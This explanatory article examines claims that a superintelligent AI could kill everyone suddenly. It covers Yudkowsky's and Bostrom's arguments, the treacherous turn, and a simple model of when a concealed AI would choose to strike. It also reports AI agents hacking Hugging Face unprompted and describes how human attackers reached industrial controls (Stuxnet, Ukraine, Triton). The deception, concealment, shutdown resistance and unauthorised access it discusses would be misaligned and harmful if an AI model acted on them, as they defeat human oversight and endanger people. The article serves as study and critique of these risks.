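# Could AI kill everyone in seconds by taking control of physical systems? The arguments and the evidence

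## What does it mean to say that AI could kill everyone in seconds?

Some researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) believe that a system far more capable than people could kill everyone in an attack that nobody saw coming. The best-known version of this claim comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long argued for it. In 2022 he wrote that losing a conflict with such a system looks at least as deadly as a world in which everybody "suddenly falls over dead within the same second".

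In Yudkowsky's illustration, microscopic self-copying machines spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's bloodstreams and strike on a timer. He offered this as a lower bound on what defeat by a superior mind would look like. He chose it because he thinks known physics permits it, but a real superior mind might use some means that no human has thought of. Proving that nobody could build the machines would therefore refute the example, but not the broader claim that a superior mind could defeat humanity. This makes the claim hard to refute, but it also leaves a sceptic little to test.

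Most people meet a different version, in which an AI takes over machines that already exist. Tom's Guide's *How AI worms could threaten cars and drones* describes how cars and drones could fall to a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. The Week's *AI*, a survey of worst cases, includes a rogue AI that tricks a nation's leaders into believing that an enemy has attacked. The film *The Terminator* influences much of this discussion. Its red-eyed cyborg has proved a seductive image for the media, according to Prothom Alo's *Will AI really destroy humanity?*, though experts dismiss the idea. People who take the danger seriously also use the comparison. The essay *AI could defeat all of us combined* likens the future it warns of to the Terminator films without the time travel or the human victory, and concedes that many readers find an AI at war with humanity "comical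 and wild".

The two versions require the AI to do different things, so an objection that defeats one may not apply to the other. Yudkowsky's AI must invent a weapon, but after that it needs very little of the world's existing machinery. The AI in the popular version needs no new science, but it must take control of a great many machines that have different owners and run different software, and most of those machines are nowhere near most people.

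### Superintelligence and misalignment

The claim that AI could suddenly kill everyone is about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including science, hacking and planning. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as saying that current models "are getting superhuman in many of their capabilities". A superintelligence would be superhuman in nearly all of them.

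Misalignment means that an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. Developers train modern systems on examples and rewards rather than writing their goals line by line, so what a system learns to pursue can differ from what they wanted. A misaligned AI need not be malicious. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is told to produce as many paper clips as possible and ends up turning the whole Earth into paper-clip factories. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* points out that people would die in this scenario because they were in the way.

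### Three speeds

"In seconds" and "suddenly" can describe how quickly an AI becomes capable, how long it prepares, or how fast people die once it acts. The killing time is the last of these, measured from the first overt act of an attack to the deaths it causes. Writers on both sides switch between the three meanings and often treat evidence about one as evidence about another.

An AI's growth in capability, its preparations and the killing itself can each happen at a different speed. A system might improve from a useful assistant to a superintelligence in one week, then work obediently for eight years while it acquires laboratories and factories, and finally release a disease that takes four months to kill. Alternatively, AI might improve gradually over thirty years, and one system might then need only an afternoon to prepare a false missile warning. The deaths would run from the first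 hour of the resulting nuclear war through the famine that follows. In Yudkowsky's illustration, the single second covers only the killing. The machines would first have to copy themselves and drift around the planet, and he doesn't say how long that would take.

AI Impacts, a project that collects arguments about the future of AI, describes two ways AI systems might take control of the future. They could accumulate social and economic power, or they could devise a plan to destroy humanity straight away. Even such a plan may take years to carry out.

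A signal can reach the far side of the Earth in roughly a tenth of a second, so an order to strike could go everywhere almost at once. Weapons travel much more slowly. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour, and a contagious disease takes days or weeks to spread through a population. For some eight billion people to die within the same second, a weapon must already be beside or inside each of them when the order arrives. AI could therefore kill everyone in seconds only after a long, worldwide preparation that nobody noticed or nobody managed to stop.

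The claim that AI could kill everyone in seconds is stronger than the claim that it could launch a surprise attack, meaning a hostile act that people do not detect until it begins. How much warning people get is separate from how quickly they die. A germ released in secret may take months to kill. People may also watch a danger build for years and then die of it in minutes.

### How many people

Claims about the death toll also need to distinguish between three outcomes. A mass-casualty event kills thousands to millions of people. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity but leaves survivors. Extinction is the death of every human, or of so many that the species cannot recover.

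Public warnings cover all of these levels. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might within months be able to take over much of the internet. Attacks on power grids, water systems and transport could follow. The Los Angeles Times judged that these might cost lives without ending humanity, which would make them a mass-casualty event at most. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, spoke of a billion deaths, a figure that David Linthicum, a consultant on AI and security, assessed in Tom's Guide's *Bill Gates warned everyone that AI could cause a billion deaths*. A billion deaths would be about one person in eight, an unprecedented global catastrophe but still very far from extinction.

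The terms used for the worst outcomes differ in meaning. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses "omnicidal" for events that kill all or almost all humans. An attack that killed 99.9 per cent of people would fit that definition and leave about eight million alive, a population that might well recover. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, used a stricter test. One of them explained in Scientific American that the team set aside global catastrophe and the collapse of society and counted only "a complete wipeout of our species". The popular term "doom" is looser than either. Some people use it to mean extinction, and others use it to mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society, which need not kill anyone.

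### What an attack would need

Any version of the claim, whatever the weapon, needs four things to hold at once.

The AI must have a reason to act. A misaligned AI would have one if its goals conflicted with human survival or if it expected people to switch it off. Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy also covers killing that nobody intends and killing intended by a state, an institution or an individual. Those dangers deserve study, but a dictator who uses AI to plan a massacre is a different case from an AI that attacks people for its own reasons.

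It must also have access to a physical system. Linthicum says it would need access to critical infrastructure, weapons, supply chains or biological systems, and the ability to act without human intervention. He thinks this is unrealistic today unless people make many bad decisions. The access can be indirect, since an AI could persuade, pay or deceive a person who has it. Breaking into computers would not be enough by itself. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models, without anyone telling them to. This is good evidence that AI systems can gain unauthorised access to other people's computers, but much weaker evidence that they could take control of missiles or water works, because a repository of AI models contains nothing that can injure anybody.

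The AI would also need lethal reach, meaning that whatever it controls must be able to kill the number of people in question. Even if it turned every car in a city into a weapon, people indoors would survive. Of all the requirements, this one differs most between mass death and extinction, because the last survivors are likely to be the people who live furthest from roads, cities and one another.

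Finally, people must fail to respond in time. Linthicum observes that a kill switch helps only if its operators know when to use it, can reach it, and have not already suffered the damage. If an attack killed everyone within seconds, no response could succeed once the killing began, which is why the argument emphasises speed. But an AI that attacks slowly could also prevent a timely response by hiding what it is doing or by disabling the people and networks that would organise a defence. And even a very fast attack fails if someone notices the preparation.

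Today's systems do not meet all four requirements. According to the same Axios article, AI would have to become much better at long-term planning, concealment, resisting shutdown and reaching real-world systems to threaten human control.

### Why the question reached the front pages

These arguments circulated for years among a fairly small group of researchers. They reached a mass audience on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a model. He wrote that the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly agreed with him. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Hubinger's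 endorsement made the warning far more explosive.

Coxon's post drew over 150 million views in two days. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) attributes part of its success to the Hugging Face attack, which had given the public a concrete example of AI agents doing what would be a crime if a person did it. She also complains that the post was vague and offered no proof. Some sceptics suspected it was marketing, since both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon had little to gain from that because he left Anthropic after four months, before any of his shares vested, he said in an interview reported in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* (2026).

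Coxon conceded later that month that he needed to work on explaining how AI would end humanity, and wrote that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, defends this difficulty in Geo News' *Doomsday tech* (2026) by saying that chimpanzees, if anyone could ask them how humans might wipe them out, would probably not give all the right answers. The analogy is a fair reason to think that any human list of methods is incomplete, but it gives no reason to think that any method could kill everyone at once. People sympathetic to the warnings have grown impatient with answers of this kind. The essay *On thinking about AI risks concretely* criticizes the dominant account of AI risk for avoiding specifics about how AIs would kill people. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI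 advisory council on frontier risks, is harsher, calling the doomsday arguments "sci-fi".

Coxon's timetable was about how quickly AI capabilities would grow. He expected systems that could "revolutionize any field overnight", and he thought that things might be out of control by the end of 2027. He told CNN that current models might hack into something and do a lot of damage to infrastructure, but that they pose no risk of extinction. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* includes this remark alongside the text of his thread.

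On 23 October Alex Turner, a former researcher at Google DeepMind, gave odds on AI killing humanity within ten years, as RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026) reported. In November Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had joined OpenAI's board two months before, told an audience in Toronto that an "AI accident" was the most likely cause of death for most of them. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) spread the remark worldwide. His fuller argument describes a less sudden process. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as seeing a high risk of a takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. He thought it reasonably likely that many would die during that transition, or shortly afterwards if people could not keep their environment habitable.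 *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that he also gave a single estimate for the coming year covering death, enslavement and collateral damage.

None of these speakers says the killing would take seconds. "Within a year" and "by the end of the decade" are dates by which something might happen, not the length of the attack. Yudkowsky's sentence is still the only one that describes everyone dying instantly.

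### The physical routes

The proposed routes differ in what an AI would have to control and how quickly people would die. The times and scales below are rough first estimates, and the evidence on each route may change them.

| Route | What an AI must control | Killing time | Plausible scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grids, water works and factories | The control computers of many separately run sites | Minutes near a chemical release; days to months where power or water fails | Mass-casualty event |
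| Cars, aircraft and other vehicles | The software or servers that many vehicles share | Seconds to minutes | Mass-casualty event |
| Nuclear weapons | The launch systems, or what leaders believe about an enemy attack | Under an hour for the first strikes; months to years for famine | Global catastrophe |
| Drones and robots | Large armed fleets and their supplies | Seconds for one victim; far longer for a population | Mass-casualty event |
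| Engineered germs | Laboratory work and a means of release | Days to months | Global catastrophe; extinction in dispute |
| Self-replicating machines | A technology that nobody has built | Seconds in theory, after a hidden spread | Extinction, if such machines are possible |

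## Why would a capable AI strike without warning, and does the argument hold?

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky have each argued at length that a superintelligence whose goals already differ from ours would, if it reasoned well, see an incentive to attack without warning. Their versions of the argument combine into six steps.

1. An AI with goals unlike ours has reason to remove people who could stop it.
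2. An open fight gives those people time to respond, and any response might succeed.
3. The AI therefore behaves well and hides its aims while it is weak.
4. Preparation that nobody detects can eventually make its success almost certain.
5. The AI waits until it reaches that point.
6. It then acts everywhere at once, so that nobody has time to interfere.

A general planning a first strike might reason in much the same way. The AI case differs in the claim that the preparation would go undetected, since no army has ever prepared in secret for a war against everyone.

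### The treacherous turn

Most of the vocabulary comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), a blog that worked through the book, reconstructs his case for doom from three theses. The first-mover thesis holds that the first superintelligence could, just by being first, gain a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let one actor dominate the world. The other two hold that a very intelligent system could have almost any final goal, and that almost any final goal would give it reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

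A large lead in weapons is not automatically decisive. The United States alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the world with them. It might well have failed if it had tried, since its early stockpile was small and the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory and army.

The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8* summarises Bostrom's account of an AI takeover in phases. Researchers build an early system that helps to improve itself and later becomes the main source of its own improvement. The AI then prepares covertly, making a long-term plan and pretending to be friendly. Finally, it carries out the plan openly, perhaps starting by killing humans to remove opposition. Bostrom lists the abilities that would matter most, including strategy, persuasion, hacking and research, and counts each as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds what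 the rest of civilisation can do combined. That is a very demanding standard, and the argument looks much stronger if one assumes that an AI has met it.

Bostrom calls the moment when the AI stops cooperating the "treacherous turn". In a passage republished as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines decades in which driverless trucks and military drones have occasional accidents, and each generation has fewer than the last. People conclude that smarter AI is safer, and this holds for every system they see until one is strong enough to win and strikes "without warning or provocation". Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that such a system is safe, because a well-meaning AI and a hostile one waiting until it could win would both behave well.

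*Treacherous Turn*, a short explanation on the Alignment Forum, argues that a weak agent benefits from trading with others and needs to stay on good terms with operators who can shut it down or change its goals. A strong agent can instead take what it wants and resist shutdown.

The AI need not have been deceptive from the start. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI's final goal is to make the sponsor of its project happy. For a long time it does this by giving helpful answers and earning money. Then it becomes intelligent enough to see that implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Earlier tests of its intentions could not have found a hostile plan, because the AI didn't have one yet.

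### Why everyone at the same moment

The treacherous turn explains why an attack might be unexpected, but not how quickly people would die. In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who funds research on AI risk, discussed in writing whether doom might come slowly.

Yudkowsky argues that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which would be a serious problem for the first. He thinks killing everyone is probably the easiest way to prevent this. In his account, an AI with that aim would conceal every hostile act while it raised its chance of success from 90 per cent to 99 and then to 99.9999. It would then kill everybody within the same second, because a visible attack would leave a small chance that somebody responded in a way it had not foreseen. Humanity might already have lost a week earlier, but people would notice nothing until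 the end.

In this argument, the AI kills everyone at once to reduce a risk that is already small, which is only a weak reason to insist on simultaneous death. If a slower method would succeed 99.99 per cent of the time, an AI would lose very little by choosing it. And if an instantaneous weapon took several more years to develop, waiting for it might add more risk than it removed.

### How long would it pay to wait?

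Yudkowsky expects the AI to stop waiting once it would lose more from further delay than it would gain from being more certain. If its goals extend to the whole universe, one loss is the distant galaxies that drift out of reach each minute, but they are a tiny fraction of what it could still reach. Discovery and competition are much bigger risks.

A simple model shows how much depends on them. Let *p* be the AI's chance of success if it acts now, *q* its chance if it acts a month later, and *h* the chance that something ruins the opportunity in the meantime. People might discover the plan, replace the system or build a rival. An AI that cares only about winning should wait if

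(1 − *h*) × *q* > *p*.

Suppose a month's preparation would raise an AI's chance of success from 90 to 95 per cent, and *h* is the chance that it is caught or overtaken during that month. If *h* is 1 per cent, waiting gives it about a 94 per cent chance overall, so it waits. If *h* is 10 per cent, waiting gives it less than 86 per cent, so it does better to act now. An AI will wait until it is nearly certain of success only if it is confident that nobody is about to catch or overtake it. Yudkowsky accepts part of this, saying that the AI would act sooner if people were about to start up a competing superintelligence.

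The model also implies that some systems would act far too early. An AI that expects its developers to replace it next month has little to lose, so it might try something with a 5 per cent chance of success. Most such attempts would fail visibly. Yudkowsky also allows that a young AI might try to escape early if it expected deletion. He thinks this sounds like a science-fiction film plot, because a sensible AI would rather give people no sign that anything was wrong. But he says that if his biases are misleading him anywhere, it is probably here, and that events may start earlier and more chaotically than he can foresee.

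### Is the best-known story sudden?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the argument for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025). The middle of the book is a story about Sable, an AI built by a fictional company called Galvanic.

Sable's attack is a surprise, but it takes more than a month to kill people, and they do respond. Sable uses what The Spectator's *The end is nigh* calls a lab-engineered "mega–cancer", and AI researchers are its first targets. According to SuperSummary's guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, people catch what seems to be a mild cold and develop cancer about a month later, by which time the virus has spread around the world. Humanity then puts all its resources into finding cures, and uses smaller versions of Sable to help design them.

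The authors made the story slow on purpose. On the book's website, *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* calls it an "especially slow and comprehensible scenario" and says that a faster one would have felt less plausible to readers. They could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and moved straight to superintelligence. Another answer, *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, presents the final chapter as their best guess at what physics allows, but calls the particular technologies speculative.

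Yudkowsky's reasoning in 2021 implies that a superintelligence would avoid using a disease that leaves people a month or more to organise. But Sable is not yet a superintelligence when it releases the virus. The story therefore supports the view that a surprise attack could work without being instantaneous, and it suggests that an AI might have to attack well before it could kill everyone at once.

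### Would the AI have reason to attack?

If an AI has a large, open-ended goal, it almost follows logically that it has reason to remove people who could stop it, because anyone who can switch it off lowers its chance of success. But an AI whose only goal was to finish a piece of work by Friday would gain very little from conquering the world. Whether training produces open-ended goals is an empirical question, and the surprise-attack argument assumes that it does. Lawfare's review of the book lists three questions it leaves open: how difficult alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

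Removing a threat also doesn't have to mean killing anyone. States settle most of their disputes without fighting because war harms both sides, and an AI might prefer a bargain for the same reason. Political scientists who study war as a failure of bargaining emphasise two obstacles. The sides may misjudge each other's strength, and each may doubt that the other will keep its word once the balance of power shifts. Both problems look worse than usual with an AI, because its abilities are hard to measure and might grow very quickly.

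Yudkowsky told Tallinn that people could not verify a superintelligence's promises once they could no longer threaten it. This seems right for an AI far stronger than humanity, but less convincing for one roughly equal to us, which would be unsure of victory and might still need human labour.

### Is intelligence the same as power?

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, argues in CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* (2026) that the paper-clip scenario "confuses intelligence with power". Anyone who wanted to turn the planet into factories would need planning permission, interest groups would go to court, and environmental activists would stand in front of the bulldozers. He thinks the world has enough friction to stop even the very intelligent from imposing their will on everyone else.

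All of his examples involve projects that people can see, and a court cannot block a plan nobody has heard of. Defenders of the argument expect the AI to gain power by ordinary means before anyone has a reason to object. One participant in a discussion on Understanding AI says that an AI with any use for money and power could surely get some, "paying or persuading people to be its hands as needed". It could also break into computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

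*AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI could do this without being superintelligent. It uses the researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimates of how much computing power it takes to train and run an AI. These imply that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for a year, equivalent to between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The comparison covers how much work the copies could do but not what they would control. They would start out on servers that people own and can turn off, which the essay accepts would make things harder for them. Much of its case depends on its judgement that a large population of AIs would probably find a way to protect itself from shutdown.

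In a review of Bostrom's book quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis questions whether more intelligence brings more power. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans an enormous gain in power over the physical world. Davis replies that a much larger earlier increase had no such effect. He suggests that a superintelligence might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, rather than as a human is to a mouse.

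Some readers in the discussion beneath that summary think culture explains the difference. Human brains have changed little in 20,000 years, while writing, tools and accumulated knowledge have transformed what people can do. This explanation supports Davis's argument, because it means intelligence alone achieves little, but it also supports Bostrom's, because an AI that learns from human writing starts with much of that knowledge.

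The best case for Walsh's objection comes from another exchange in the same discussion. One reader worried that an AI could acquire a large part of the world's wealth by trading shares. Another replied that governments would permanently close the stock markets before they accepted this. Wealth is useful only while other people honour it, and they can stop once they notice the problem. An AI would therefore need either power that people could not take back or a way to hide its power. Friction doesn't make that impossible, but every purchase, employee and building adds to what the AI must hide.

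### Experiments take time

An AI that wanted a new weapon would also have to make it work, and thinking faster does not speed up physical tests. In the *Understanding AI* discussion, the other participant calls this part of research "perspiration". He grants that a million AIs thinking at a hundred times human speed could come up with a rocket, but he sees experiments and other physical work as the limit.

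In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations change slowly and because learning by trial and error is slow where mistakes are dangerous. They also argue that an AI would have to prove itself in less critical work before anyone trusted it with important decisions. Bostrom's treacherous turn directly challenges this last point, since a patient hostile AI would behave well in that work until it was trusted. It does not affect their point about slow learning, which applies whether or not the AI is honest.

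Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence would need far fewer experiments than people. At 10,000 times human speed, it could do a thousand years of thinking in about a month. It would run simulations, learn more from existing data and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Their "best wild guess" is that the AI would take less than a week to learn how to design new forms of life.

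Their main evidence is protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. In 2006 Yudkowsky sketched a scenario in which a superintelligence solved this problem for a few carefully chosen proteins. Critics called this fantasy or said it would take a very long series of experiments. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold models, which are nowhere near superintelligent, then solved most of the problem between 2018 and 2022.

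AlphaFold is a fair answer to the critics who thought protein folding might be insoluble, but it is much weaker evidence that an AI could do without experiments. It learned from a public archive of protein structures that laboratories had spent about fifty years measuring, and no such archive exists for a weapon that nobody has built. Predicting the shape of a natural protein is also very different from designing a working machine. Yudkowsky and Soares say the remaining engineering does not look hard for an ultrafast mind, but they offer little support for this beyond the fact that earlier critics concentrated on protein folding.

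Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* says that "almost nobody" tries to estimate how long an AI would need to develop a particular technology. It proposes choosing a technology, specifying the number, speed and equipment of the AI workers, and then working out the time or resources required. Estimates of "less than a week" and "decades" for a weapon that could kill everyone are both guesses until somebody does this.

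An attack that lasts one second could still take ten years of research, and the AI would have to keep that research secret throughout. If the chance of discovery were only 1 per cent a month, the AI would have about a 30 per cent chance of remaining undetected for the full ten years. Slow research therefore makes it much harder for an AI to become nearly certain of success.

### Would weaker systems fail first?

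Paul Christiano has argued with Yudkowsky about this for years. Both believe misaligned AI could be catastrophic, but they disagree mostly about what the world will look like just before AI becomes capable of causing a catastrophe. Christiano expects very fast but continuous progress. In 2018 he predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He thinks AIs that could almost defeat humanity will come before one that certainly could. Some of those earlier AIs might try and fail, and others would help people defend themselves. Yudkowsky thinks a system that becomes capable enough will improve itself abruptly, so people can learn little about it from its weaker predecessors.

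People can interpret past breakthroughs to fit either view. AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, looked like a sudden leap to the public. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten, a blog that covered the debate, notes that AlphaGo's main components had appeared in published papers years earlier. The reader still considers it a leap, because combining the components achieved far more than any one or two could alone. Someone who had followed those papers might have called AlphaGo the next step.

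In 2021 Christiano gave AI about an 8 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved gold-medal scores in July 2025. The result slightly favours Yudkowsky, but both men had thought it unlikely, and steady but faster-than-expected progress would explain it equally well.

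A sudden jump would be more likely if the first dangerous AI worked on different principles from today's. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet, and cites the human brain as proof. It predicts that systems built on this core will need "frighteningly little training compute". A small project might then produce a dangerous AI with hardly any forerunners. If the danger comes instead from larger versions of current models, there should be plenty of forerunners to learn from.

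Yudkowsky and Soares don't think their conclusion depends on a sudden jump in AI capability. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?* they observe that human society diverged from chimpanzee society slowly at first, but the gap is now enormous. Gradual progress gives people more time, but *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* warns that time helps only if humanity uses it to change course.

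People may not heed a visible failure, for several reasons. In Bostrom's story, each accident leads to better engineering, which makes people trust the next system more. *AI could defeat all of us combined* predicts some warning signs, but compares the situation to a civil war, in which people can go from not fighting to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together. Yudkowsky points out that institutions had changed very little even though Covid-19 had killed 600,000 Americans by the time he was writing. Stuart Russell told the news agency AFP, in an article carried by Prothom Alo, that governments may not act until there is a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl.

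Companies and governments do react to failures they can see, but the evidence from 2026 is mixed. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI halted the training of its latest models, though only for two weeks, and then resumed under tighter controls. National security concerns delayed some releases by OpenAI and Anthropic. In the same year, however, Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks of its models. If companies and governments ignored years of failures and an AI then killed everyone, Yudkowsky would have been right about the outcome, but the attack would not have come without warning.

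### Predicting the winner but not the moves

When sceptics ask how a superintelligence would defeat humanity, people who believe it would win often answer that nobody can know. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can expect to lose without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly find it hard to say which method an AI would use but "very easy" to say that it could defeat humanity. They compare us to Aztec warriors who see a large ship on the horizon and cannot guess that the men on board carry guns. They think the worst surprises would come in areas that science understands poorly, such as biology and the human brain. Russell's remark about chimpanzees makes a similar point.

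Walsh calls this an "annoying catch-22 paradox", because we would have to be superintelligent to know what a superintelligence could do. He has a point, since failing to find a workable method could never count against the claim.

The chess comparison also favours the argument more than it seems to. We can predict that a beginner will lose to a grandmaster because people have played millions of games under fixed rules, with equal forces on each side. If the grandmaster started with few enough pieces, the beginner would win. Nobody has observed a contest between humanity and a superintelligence, and an AI that starts out on other people's servers may have far fewer resources than its opponents.

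The conquest of the Aztecs is also a poor model for sudden defeat. It took Hernán Cortés about two years, and he depended on smallpox and many thousands of indigenous allies as well as guns. The conquest does support the idea that a small force with better technology can recruit an army from among the people it finds.

If people cannot foresee the method, they also cannot foresee how fast it would kill. Yudkowsky relies instead on his lower bound, that a superintelligence should do at least as well by its own standards as any plan a human can think of. This follows only if the human's plan would work, and Yudkowsky's plan depends on machines that nobody has built.

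Parts of the argument can still be tested. Researchers can measure how well AI systems persuade people, how much laboratory time they save and how reliably they carry out long plans. Tests of good behaviour are less informative, because an AI planning a treacherous turn would also behave well until it struck.

### Which premises matter most

Most of the reasoning about concealment is sound if the AI is patient, very capable and has open-ended goals. Such a system would do better to avoid a fight it might lose and, all else equal, would prefer a fast attack to a slow one. The argument's empirical claims are much less secure. Nobody has established that training will produce such goals, that intelligence will turn into power quickly enough, or that weaker systems won't reveal the danger first.

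The argument depends most on the claim that an AI could prepare undetected until it was almost certain to succeed. If the AI expected people to discover it, the same incentives might lead it to bargain with them, or to attack early at poor odds, and people might well survive the attack. If it could prepare undetected, a surprise attack becomes a serious possibility, but killing everyone in seconds would still require a weapon that can reach everyone in that time. An AI's incentives can explain why it would want such a weapon, but they don't show that one can exist.

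## Could an AI take over power grids, water works and factories?

Power lines and water pipes reach the homes of most people on Earth, so an AI might try to use them as a weapon instead of inventing one. It could do serious damage by breaking into industrial control systems, the computers that run the equipment in power stations, water works and factories. But to harm people everywhere, it would have to break into a great many separately run sites, and most of the deaths would come from cold, illness and accidents over the following days and weeks.

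### From an office computer to a moving machine

Attacks on a plant usually begin on its business network, which connects to the internet and which staff use to read email and pay suppliers. Operators run the equipment from a separate control network, where their screens show pressures, temperatures and flows. A firewall usually stands between the two networks, but some data has to cross it because managers want production figures and engineers want to log in from home.

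The control network links the operators' screens to programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that each control a few pieces of equipment. A controller reads sensors and sends signals that open a valve, start a pump or trip a circuit breaker, a large switch that disconnects a power line. Many controllers do not check who sent a command, so an intruder who reaches this network can often operate the same equipment as the staff.

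Operating a machine is much easier than wrecking it. Ralph Langner's *To kill a centrifuge*, a study of the Stuxnet attack on Iran, divides such an attack into three layers. Attackers spread through ordinary computers, then manipulate the control system, and finally exploit a physical weakness in the machine itself. Without such a weakness, they can usually do no more than switch things off. Some machines do have one, such as the diesel generator that Idaho National Laboratory destroyed with a simulated cyberattack in 2007. The Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016) credits that experiment with first bringing the danger wide news coverage.

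Dangerous plants also have a separate safety system that uses its own sensors and controllers to shut the process down if pressure or temperature passes a limit. Some protections don't involve a computer. A relief valve opens at a set pressure regardless of the software, and operators can close valves by hand or switch a motor to local control. To cause an explosion rather than a stoppage, an attacker must defeat all these protections before anyone intervenes.

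### What an air gap does and does not prevent

An air gap physically separates a computer from outside networks. It prevents an attacker from logging in over the internet, watching the plant respond and adjusting the attack, but somebody can still carry a program inside.

The control systems at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz were not connected to the internet. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, infer that Stuxnet reached them on a removable drive, perhaps carried by staff who did not know it was infected. This could have taken months. Stuxnet's makers could not control it once it was inside, so it had to contain every instruction it would need. Langner points out that an ordinary change to the plant's configuration could have made it useless.

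Some plants are also less isolated than their owners believe. Attackers reached a Polish heat and power plant in December 2025 through a private mobile network, according to the *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team. The network's settings let any device on it contact any other. CERT Polska found that this mistake was common in Poland and believes it is widespread elsewhere.

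A superintelligence could probably get across most air gaps, if only by deceiving an employee. But to be nearly certain of success at thousands of plants, it would also have to know that its program had reached each one and still matched the equipment there, and an air gap makes both hard to check.

### What human attackers have achieved

The best-documented attacks on industrial equipment took months or years to prepare. None of them is known to have killed anyone.

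| Attack | Preparation | Physical effect | Reported deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered in 2010 | Years | About 1,000 centrifuges broken, probably by the attack | None |
| Ukraine's grid, December 2015 | About six months | 225,000 customers without power for one to six hours | None |
| Ukraine's grid, December 2016 | Months | Part of Kyiv without power for about an hour | None |
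| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | Up to three years | A petrochemical plant shut down safely | None |
| Poland's energy sector, December 2025 | Up to nine months | A short outage at one heat and power plant | None |

Stuxnet attacked centrifuges, fragile tubes that enrich uranium by spinning at about 63,000 revolutions a minute. One version sent commands to speed them up to 84,600 for fifteen minutes. About a month later it sent commands to slow them almost to a stop and then speed them up again, and it kept alternating between the two attacks at monthly intervals. An older, more complex version raised the gas pressure while operators' screens replayed 21 seconds of normal readings in a loop. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, a little over a tenth of the peak number installed, though Albright and colleagues could not prove that Stuxnet had broken them. Langner estimates the attack set Iran's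 nuclear programme back two years.

The 2015 attack on Ukraine was much simpler. After about six months of reconnaissance (Hunton, *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack*), attackers remotely opened breakers at three regional power companies within half an hour of one another. They also erased software and tried to interrupt backup power to slow the repairs, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*. The companies switched to manual operation and restored power in one to six hours (OT Security Notes, 2026).

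A year later the attackers used a program that could operate breakers automatically, and part of Kyiv lost power for about an hour. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at the security company Dragos, concluded in 2019 that they had also tried and failed to disable protective equipment, so that engineers would damage the grid when they restored power.

The Triton attack is the most worrying of these cases because the attackers could reprogram the safety controllers that were supposed to shut the Saudi plant down in an emergency. If they had succeeded, they might have been able to create dangerous conditions that no automatic system would have stopped. But a mistake in their program caused the safety system to shut the plant down, which led investigators to the intrusion.

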